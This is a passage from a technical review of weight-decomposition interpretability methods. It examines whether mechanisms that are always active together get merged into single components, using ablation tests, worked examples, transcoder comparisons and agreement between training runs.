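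Removing one subcomponent lowers the log-odds by 1.86, and removing the other lowers them by 1.32. If these effects were additive, removing both would leave a probability of 0.048, almost exactly the measured value. On this prompt, the two subcomponents seem to contribute nearly independently, even though the researchers' tracing suggested that one partly feeds the other.

Within a single matrix, additive effects are much weaker evidence. If everything after a jointly active block is linear, the effects of its pieces add up exactly, however the block is split. For the identity matrix, they add up for both the axis pieces and the rotated pieces.

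The assumption that separate mechanisms affect separate outputs would justify preferring the axis pieces, but it can be wrong. In the engineer's matrix from the discussion of jointly active blocks, one of the two mechanisms writes to both outputs. Under the assumption, one would split the matrix into rows, one per output, but neither row matches a mechanism the engineer put in.

A large effect from removing a part is poor evidence that the part has a function of its own, because removal can also disturb the network for uninteresting reasons. In the bracket example, one subcomponent of the last attention layer's output matrix seems to act as a constant offset. Removing it essentially destroyed the prediction, whereas removing all the others the researchers had traced in that matrix only lowered the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is probably because the offset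 sets the usual size of the activations, not because it does anything sophisticated.

A small effect can mislead too, because networks often have backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that two units can have identical activations, derivatives and single-removal effects and still play different roles. In its example, the output contains the term

$$q+(1-q)\,a_b,$$

where $q$ is 1 while a primary unit works and 0 after its removal, and $a_b$ is the activation of a backup. While $q=1$, removing the backup changes nothing, and neither does removing a third unit that is irrelevant. Once $q=0$, the output depends entirely on the backup, and the irrelevant unit still has no effect. Only removing units together can distinguish the two.

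Backup mechanisms create a different problem for the strict removal condition. If either of two mechanisms is enough by itself, a decomposition can label either one active and the other inactive and still pass the test. Minimality favours leaving one out. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network with two attention layers to copy a number, randomly switching off one layer or the other so that each learned the whole task. The decomposition then missed many of the attention subcomponents. A decomposition may therefore omit one of two mechanisms that always act together, rather than merging or mixing them.

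One way to look for hidden backups is to remove a part twice, once from the full network and once from a reduced network containing only the active parts. If a backup is among the inactive parts, the removal does more damage in the reduced network. This test gave preliminary evidence of such backups in a decomposition for CSS code. It is informative for only a small fraction of parts, because removing the part from the full network must do almost no damage.

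### Rewiring a part

A more demanding test changes the output of an active part. Vigouroux and Sharkey experimented on a 12-layer model that completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". In two matrices of one layer, they took a part specific to each prompt and swapped the parts' output vectors, rescaled to suit the new inputs. The model then completed the numpy prompt with "pd" and the pandas prompt with "np". Its predictions on most other text barely changed, with a divergence below 0.1.

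This is good evidence for those pieces, because none of the training losses rewards a successful exchange. However, the test covered only these two pairs, and it relied on pieces that are active on different prompts, so the data had already separated them.

Bushnaq and colleagues similarly edited a piece that was active on the first character of emoticons, replacing its output vector so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit's success supports the claim that the piece responds specifically to emoticons. It gives no evidence about the piece's original output vector, which the edit discards. In a jointly active block, any mixture of the pieces could trigger such an edit just as specifically.

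### Hidden activations and nonlinear interactions

A decomposition might reproduce a network's outputs through the wrong intermediate steps. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues sometimes added a loss that trained the chosen components to reproduce some of the network's hidden activations as well. They used this loss on their compressed-computation networks with one and two layers.

Requiring activations to match the original network's could exclude some alternatives that span several matrices. In an attention layer, for example, the query and key pieces may rotate the queries and keys in the same way, which leaves their dot products and the output unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that some of this happens in their decompositions. Requiring the queries and keys to match the original ones would prevent it.

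Mixing inside one matrix, however, does not change the sum of the pieces, so the activations after that matrix are identical and every split passes the test. In the one-layer compressed-computation network, even with the extra loss, the attribution-based method divided the output matrix into about 100 pieces, a result that the later work describes as wrong.

Matching also assumes that inactive components contribute nothing to the activations. Theories of superposition predict instead that they contribute noise, which the next nonlinearity filters out. If the activations had to match exactly before that nonlinearity, a decomposition would have to count the sources of the noise as active. Braun and colleagues regard the right balance as an open problem.

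Nonlinearities can provide evidence that activations before them cannot. Take again the identity block that feeds two units computing $\max(0,h-1)$, and give it the input $(3,2)$. Then compare the output of both pieces together with the sum of their separate outputs:

| Split | Both pieces | First piece only | Second piece only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the axes | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
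| Rotated by 45 degrees | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Oblique | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Both units output zero when neither piece is present. Only the axis pieces act independently, so this comparison selects them even if the block is active on every input.

This ablation test assumes that separate mechanisms don't interact, which will often be false in a network that shares neurons among many functions. It also can't distinguish between splits if everything downstream is linear, because the difference is then zero for every split. None of the three main decomposition methods trains on such a comparison. The interaction score that Bushnaq and colleagues tried is related, but it doesn't involve removing any active pieces.

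### Small changes to the weights

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses very small changes to the weights instead of removing components. For each input, the method picks another input at random and measures how different the two outputs are. The gradient of this difference shows which weight changes would affect it most. The method learns low-rank directions in weight space such that a few of them can reconstruct each gradient. Unlike components, these directions need not sum to the original weights.

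In one test, a small network computed weighted sums of ten inputs that occurred independently, and the method found one direction for each input. In another test, 30 inputs came in six groups of five, and the members of a group were always present or absent together. The method found one direction for each group.

The experiment's setup made merging almost unavoidable, so the result isn't direct evidence that co-occurrence causes merging. The method had only eight directions, so it couldn't have found 30 separate ones. It also rebuilt the gradients from the largest tenth of the coefficients, which allows an average of only 0.8 directions per input. The experiment shows that the method can find the groups, but not that it would still find groups rather than individual inputs if it had room for both.

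Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights of other toy networks along the learned directions. The outputs changed mostly for the inputs relevant to each direction, even after fairly large steps in a nonlinear network that squares its inputs. Unlike the strict removal test, this test changes parts that are in use. But two mechanisms that always act together are relevant to the same inputs, so a direction that mixes them would look just as specific.

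The method assumes that gradients at the trained weights predict the effects of larger changes. This assumption worked well on the toy networks, but Chrisman and colleagues don't know whether it holds for all circuits. On one attention block of a small language model, 100 directions left a reconstruction error of 40%. They think this may be because 100 directions were too few.

### Changing the data

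The most direct way to separate two mechanisms is to find inputs on which one acts without the other. The choice of inputs can greatly change the decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the four-layer language model from the 2026 paper using only the numpy and pandas prompts as targets and found 77 subcomponents. In the decomposition based on the full data, the same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents.

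They attribute much of this difference to merging. Suppose two pieces of one matrix always read the constants $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the target prompts. Then on those prompts

$$\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^\top\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^\top\mathbf{x}=a_1\mathbf{u}_1+a_2\mathbf{u}_2=\Big(\mathbf{u}_1+\frac{a_2}{a_1}\mathbf{u}_2\Big)\mathbf{v}_1^\top\mathbf{x},$$

so a single rank-one piece can replace both. The network and its weights are the same in both decompositions, so the choice of data can decide whether two pieces stay separate. (The two runs also used different methods and settings, which may account for some of the gap.)

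The toy network with a hidden identity matrix shows the same effect more simply. When the targets contained only one of the network's five features, the method found one piece of the identity, which copied that feature's direction. With three features, it found two pieces that together made up the whole matrix.

Inputs outside the target set also provide information. Vigouroux and Sharkey train on ordinary text alongside the target prompts, and put everything the targets don't use into a catch-all component for each matrix. The pieces have to interfere as little as possible with the ordinary text. When they left out both this text and the catch-all components, the pieces still reproduced the target outputs, but removing any of them did heavy damage on other inputs. The extra text can also correct a piece's label. One piece found with CSS code as the target responds to indentation in CSS but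 not in Python, which CSS alone could not have shown.

A few new inputs may not be enough to separate two mechanisms that are nearly always active together. The pair in the earlier example is active together on 980 inputs and separately on 20. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha=16$, the clustering step keeps them apart only if there are at least 814 inputs on which just one is active. Repeating the existing 20 inputs to add a total of about 800 copies would work as well as adding 800 new examples, so changing the mix of data can change the grouping without providing any new evidence about the network.

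Some pairs of mechanisms have no natural inputs that separate them. For example, the query and key pieces that attend to the previous token are both active on almost every token, because almost every token has a predecessor. One could construct artificial activations that activate one mechanism but not the other. This assumes that the network treats artificial activations as it treats natural ones, although it was never trained on them.

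Normalisation is one reason why removing one mechanism might not leave the others unaffected. The language model in the 2026 paper rescales its activation vectors to a standard size before each layer. If an activation vector is $(3,4)$ and the 4 is set to zero, the remaining entry after rescaling is two thirds larger than it would have been with the 4 present. The surviving mechanism then receives an input that may never occur with real text. The change would usually be smaller in a vector with hundreds of entries, but it could still matter if the missing mechanism normally contributes a large share of the vector's size.

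Even if the network behaves normally, the choice of artificial inputs can determine which decomposition a researcher finds. For an identity matrix followed only by linear steps, the activation $(3,0)$ needs either one axis piece or both rotated pieces, while $(2,2)$ needs either both axis pieces or one rotated piece. Inputs constructed along the axes will therefore yield the axis pieces, and inputs along the diagonals will yield the rotated ones.

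## Consequences for finding mechanisms

If two parts of a network are used on exactly the same inputs, a decomposition that reports them as one part may be wrong, or the two may be a single mechanism. The papers that introduced these methods leave this question open.

### One mechanism or two

The argument for counting two parts as one mechanism starts from the premise that a decomposition should explain what a network does on some range of inputs. If the network never uses the two parts separately on that range, listing them separately makes the explanation longer without improving any prediction of the output, so the shorter explanation is better. The argument also depends on the premise that a network's mechanisms are whatever the best explanation lists. Braun and colleagues accept this, since they consider it reasonable to define mechanisms as the components that minimise description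 length.

When Filan raised the example of the car, Sharkey similarly suggested that the speedometer belongs to the same causal process as the engine, so there may be no basis for separating them. The brakes are different because a car that isn't braking drives just as well without them.

The argument for two mechanisms starts from the different jobs the parts do. The steering wheel sets the car's direction and the speedometer displays its speed, and a mechanic can replace either without touching the other. Filan pointed out that a mechanic could also run the car on a treadmill, where the speedometer matters and the steering wheel doesn't. On this view, whether two parts are separate mechanisms depends on what would happen if someone edited or removed one of them or used the network on new data, not on whether they always act at the same time, which is a fact about the data.

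Braun and colleagues rely on a similar intuition when they say that components should match a cat mechanism and a car mechanism, but not a "cat OR car" mechanism unless the network actually has one. Their criteria produce this result because cats and cars usually appear separately. If every picture of a cat also contained a car, the shortest description would have a single component for both.

Sharkey's indecision about whether a true decomposition exists arose when Filan asked why training would find parts that different inputs share, since it only limits how many parts each input uses. Sharkey answered, roughly, that the components are drawn towards the mechanisms the network actually uses. Filan observed that this assumes such mechanisms exist, and Sharkey then leaned instead towards the view that we simply prefer the shortest and simplest explanation.

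Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) assume only that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, since otherwise it would have no separable parts. This assumption doesn't help with mechanisms that the network uses on every input.

Specifying the purpose of a decomposition resolves much of the disagreement. Merging two jobs is harmless for predicting outputs on the same kind of data. But Bushnaq and colleagues want to decompose weights partly because it should make a model easier to edit and its behaviour on different data easier to predict. For those purposes, merging two jobs that could occur separately is an error, even if it gives the shortest description.

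### Two unrelated circuits that are always on

A very small network makes the difference concrete. It has two inputs, two neurons and two outputs:

$$y_1=2\,\text{ReLU}(x_1),\qquad y_2=3\,\text{ReLU}(x_2).$$

Each circuit has one rank-one piece in the input matrix and one in the output matrix. If both inputs are always positive and vary independently, the network uses both circuits on every example, and the shortest description merges them.

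Both descriptions give the output $(2,3)$ for the input $(1,1)$. Removing the first circuit's component turns off only that circuit and gives $(0,3)$. Removing the merged component gives $(0,0)$, and halving its weights gives $(0.5,0.75)$. Scaling the merged component as a whole cannot turn off one output and leave the other unchanged.

Adding data in which $x_2$ is negative leaves the weights unchanged, but the second circuit is idle on those inputs. With $\alpha=16$, the shortest description separates the circuits once the second is idle on more than about 6% of inputs. If mechanisms belong to the network alone, adding data shouldn't change their number. The change is less strange if a mechanism is a property of a network together with a set of inputs.

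The merged component still contains all the original weights, and inspecting it shows that $x_1$ has no path to $y_2$. Merging has therefore only postponed the last step of the analysis, which is to separate the mechanisms. In a matrix with hundreds of rows, however, two independent circuits may be spread over the same entries, and separating them could take most of the effort.

The early experiments barely tested cases where several mechanisms serve the same feature. Filan objected that the experiments focused on how a network represents each input feature, whereas a real network might need five mechanisms for one feature, and Sharkey shared this concern. In most of the toy networks, each known mechanism serves one feature that appears independently of the others, so success there doesn't show that the method can separate mechanisms that serve the same feature.

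### What merging protects against

A method that never treated jointly used parts as a unit might lack a clear point at which to stop dividing. Transcoders, the sparse networks trained to imitate a layer, have this problem. Suppose a layer copies two numbers, and its inputs lie along five directions spaced evenly around a circle. A transcoder with five latents can give each direction its own latent, so only one is active at a time. With 1,000 directions, it could use 1,000 latents. Bushnaq and colleagues note that, in the extreme, a transcoder could assign a latent to every training example and memorise the data.

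A weight decomposition can't do this because its pieces must add up to the original matrix. If $\mathbf{d}_k$ is one of the five directions, with length 1, the piece that copies it is $\mathbf{d}_k\mathbf{d}_k^\top$. Together the five pieces give

$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathbf{d}_k\mathbf{d}_k^\top=\frac52\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is two and a half times too large. Shrinking each piece to 40% of its size corrects the sum, but then no piece is strong enough to handle its own direction. Adding a sixth piece to cancel the excess fails the removal test, because removing only that piece makes the output too large again.

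Braun and colleagues therefore expect a linear map that the network always uses in full to remain one component, however many components are available.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for such splitting in their 67-million-parameter language model. They repeated the decomposition with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the original 38,912 subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were active at least once per million tokens. (The 9,972 reported for the main decomposition uses a different threshold, based on average importance.) The accuracy and the number active per input also stayed about the same, so the extra subcomponents went unused.

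They compared this with transcoders of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. Some imitated a single layer, and others were cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to several layers. Both kinds used nearly all their latents at either size.

A larger transcoder might have found more real features, so Bushnaq and colleagues also checked whether latents in the smaller one had several close counterparts in the larger one. They counted two latents as a match if their output vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57% of the smaller one's latents had more than one match, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest weight decompositions.

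The 2.7% is weaker evidence than it looks. Even two decompositions with identical settings have an average best similarity of only 0.48 between output vectors, so many subcomponents may have no match above 0.5, let alone two. The constant number of subcomponents in use is more convincing, and is good evidence against endless splitting. It doesn't show whether subcomponents merge mechanisms, because a subcomponent that combines two mechanisms would also stay the same as capacity grows.

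### What merging costs

Computations that a network performs on every input tend to end up in one component. In the language model, the query and key subcomponents that attend to the previous token are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. They must therefore be active together on at least 96.5% of tokens, well above the rate needed for clustering with $\alpha=16$ to merge them.

Merging looks right in this case because of how the two pieces affect attention, not because they co-activate. A query piece and a key piece affect attention through the inner product of their output vectors, adjusted for the distance between the two positions in the text. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this pair interacts most strongly at short distances. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces in the layer changed average attention very little.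 An always-active piece with an unrelated function could have the same co-activation rate without showing either effect.

Even so, the number of mechanisms is unclear. The pair works across several attention heads, which move information through non-overlapping subspaces. One could describe this as a single mechanism for attending to earlier positions, or as several that each retrieve different information.

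Components also depend on the dataset, as Vigouroux and Sharkey found with their Python prompts. Explanations of single prompts can be just as specific to their inputs. For "The princess lost", Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents that predict "her" with everything else removed. They found another six that predict "his" for "The prince lost".

When the model ran on the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents selected for the prince prompt, it predicted "his". The male pronoun may be the default unless something contradicts it. A decomposition trained on a dataset with only male characters would then be unlikely to isolate the mechanism that overrides this default. The sets of six also omit many subcomponents that the prompts need under the harsher removal test. The princess prompt needs about 150 and the prince prompt about 160, of which 95 are the same subcomponents at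 the same positions.

The most practical consequence is that one can't edit or remove half of a merged component. Bushnaq and colleagues were able to edit the model's emoticons because that function had inputs of its own. They found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond specifically to the first character of an emoticon, and edited only one. They say they chose the task because few subcomponents seemed to be involved and those did little else.

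If those six are always active together, their individual output vectors may be arbitrary mixtures. This did not affect the edit, but it would matter to someone who wanted to remove one of the six and keep the function of the other five.

Ordinary fine-tuning, using small adjustments to the same matrix, caused fewer side effects near emoticons than the edit did, even with ten training examples. With 947 examples, it also caused fewer across all text. Editing a component by hand has the advantage that one knows what one is changing, but merging weakens that advantage.

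### How much grouping a language model needs

These problems would be small if real networks had few parts that always act together. In the main decomposition, only about 2% of the subcomponents in use are active at a typical position, but the counts differ a lot between layers. The second layer has 848 subcomponents in use, with about 19 active at a time, while the fourth has 3,472, with 92 active.

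Bushnaq and colleagues rarely needed groups to interpret the subcomponents, and the few they used look sensible. In their analysis of closing brackets, one group combined a value subcomponent in one attention layer with two in the next. All three are active mainly on left angle brackets. Another group contained four subcomponents that respond to opening brackets, opening quotation marks and the beginnings of links.

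However, interpretability in this sense mostly concerns when a subcomponent is active. A language model wrote the labels from samples of text on which each subcomponent was active, and from the tokens that commonly appeared or that the decomposed model predicted there. A subcomponent that performed two functions on the same texts could easily get a clear label, and could also pass the odd-one-out test that Bushnaq and colleagues used as a second check.

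The active subcomponents also don't account for everything the model does. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the model with only the active subcomponents, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the threshold for counting a subcomponent as active. The original model had reached a loss in that range after 8% to 12% of its training. Subcomponents that seem to act at different times might overlap more in a decomposition that left less out.

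Transcoders did worse than the weight decomposition when Bushnaq and colleagues trained them in the usual way, to reproduce each layer's activations. Transcoders trained on the model's final output could do better, but only under the conditions they were trained in. The best of those trained on clean activations raised the loss by 0.18 when given clean activations, but transcoders of this kind raised it by about 2.9 to 3.5 when given activations containing errors from earlier transcoders. The weight decomposition raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in every setting.

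This result suggests that the weight decomposition stays closer to the original computation, while transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors. It doesn't show whether mechanisms that are active together have been merged, because running a merged component gives the same output as running its two halves.

There is little evidence from other models. Earlier work applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 small and found induction heads in a toy transformer. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that none of these applications measured how well a decomposition survives worst-case removals, and that the GPT-2 work lacked their additional losses, including the frequency penalty. The earlier work therefore doesn't establish how well the current method separates mechanisms in a real model.

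Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on simple stories, and found its components cleaner than those of the larger model. The smaller model may have cleaner mechanisms, but simple stories also give mechanisms fewer chances to act separately, so some of the difference could come from the decomposition merging distinct mechanisms into one component.

### Agreement between training runs

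If a network has one correct decomposition, different training runs of a decomposition method should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran their method with five random seeds. For each vector or piece in one run, they found the most similar one in another run, then averaged these similarities into a score, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| What was compared | Agreement | Agreement before training |
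|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of subcomponents | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input vectors of subcomponents | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Components after clustering | 0.32 | |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.44 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the model's output | 0.35 | |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.81 | |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on activations | 0.61 | |

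The decompositions agree much more than chance would predict, but they are far from identical. Jointly active blocks would cause some disagreement. For example, suppose one run splits a $2\times2$ identity matrix along the axes and another splits it at 45 degrees. Both pairs of rank-one pieces add up to the same matrix, but between runs the output vectors have a similarity of 0.71 and the rank-one pieces only 0.50.

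If mixing within blocks were the main cause of disagreement between runs, comparing whole components should raise agreement a lot, because mixing doesn't change a block's sum. Clustering subcomponents into components raised agreement only from 0.28 to 0.32. This suggests other causes, such as imperfect optimisation, but isn't conclusive, because the runs may have grouped their subcomponents differently and many components may contain only one subcomponent. A better test would find blocks that are active on the same inputs in both runs and compare only their sums.

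The transcoders with the best agreement were per-layer ones trained on activations, but latents in this kind of transcoder split when the dictionary grows. Agreement at one dictionary size therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right number of parts.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these scores matter. They suspect that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to its computation. Jointly active blocks are one source of such a space. They care more that a decomposition reflects the network's mechanisms than that every run returns the same decomposition.

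### Several valid explanations of one network

Other research on uniqueness studies circuits instead of weight components. Méloux and colleagues exhaustively searched small networks. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Two strategies for explaining how a network computes XOR each produced multiple explanations. The first was to find subnetworks that compute XOR by themselves and then assign logical operations to their neurons. This produced many perfect subnetworks, each with several valid interpretations. The second was to start with two candidate algorithms and look for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the values of those steps were changed. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, each in more than one place.

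The existence of multiple subnetworks doesn't bear directly on mechanisms that always act together, but the existence of multiple interpretations is more relevant. Even with the neurons fixed and their behaviour known, more than one account of their roles fits, much as more than one account fits the pieces of a jointly active block.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that one could either accept several explanations, if each allows prediction or control, or adopt stricter criteria. When two mechanisms are active together, accepting several explanations works as long as nobody needs to change one mechanism without the other.

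Braun and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Bussmann and colleagues that the latents of sparse autoencoders are not canonical units of analysis. A latent for Einstein, for example, pointed in a similar direction to latents for physics, Germany and famous people. This is closer to the problem of co-occurrence, because a text about Einstein is nearly always about a famous physicist. Braun and colleagues think the directions are similar because the network applies its physics mechanisms to Einstein too. Those mechanisms also act on texts about other physicists, so a weight decomposition can use those texts to separate them from anything specific to Einstein.

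Several 2026 papers have studied this question in larger models. One of them, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, varied the inputs to Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters while keeping the task the same. The search found circuits with different structures that did the same thing and could replace one another. This makes it harder to use new data to separate mechanisms. A decomposition may change because the new data revealed a second mechanism, or because the search found a different but equivalent description of the same mechanism.

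*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique. But when it varied seven choices that a researcher makes during circuit analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Someone comparing two decompositions therefore has to test whether they behave alike when edited or partly removed, rather than assume that they differ only in presentation.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) comes closest to the test needed for jointly active parts. It took groups of neurons that seemed responsible for answers in three families of language models, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high. Unlike the standard removal test for weight decompositions, this test removes parts that the network is using. Applied to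 a jointly active block, it could show whether each piece has its own effect, but it would test only the pieces that the decomposition returned.
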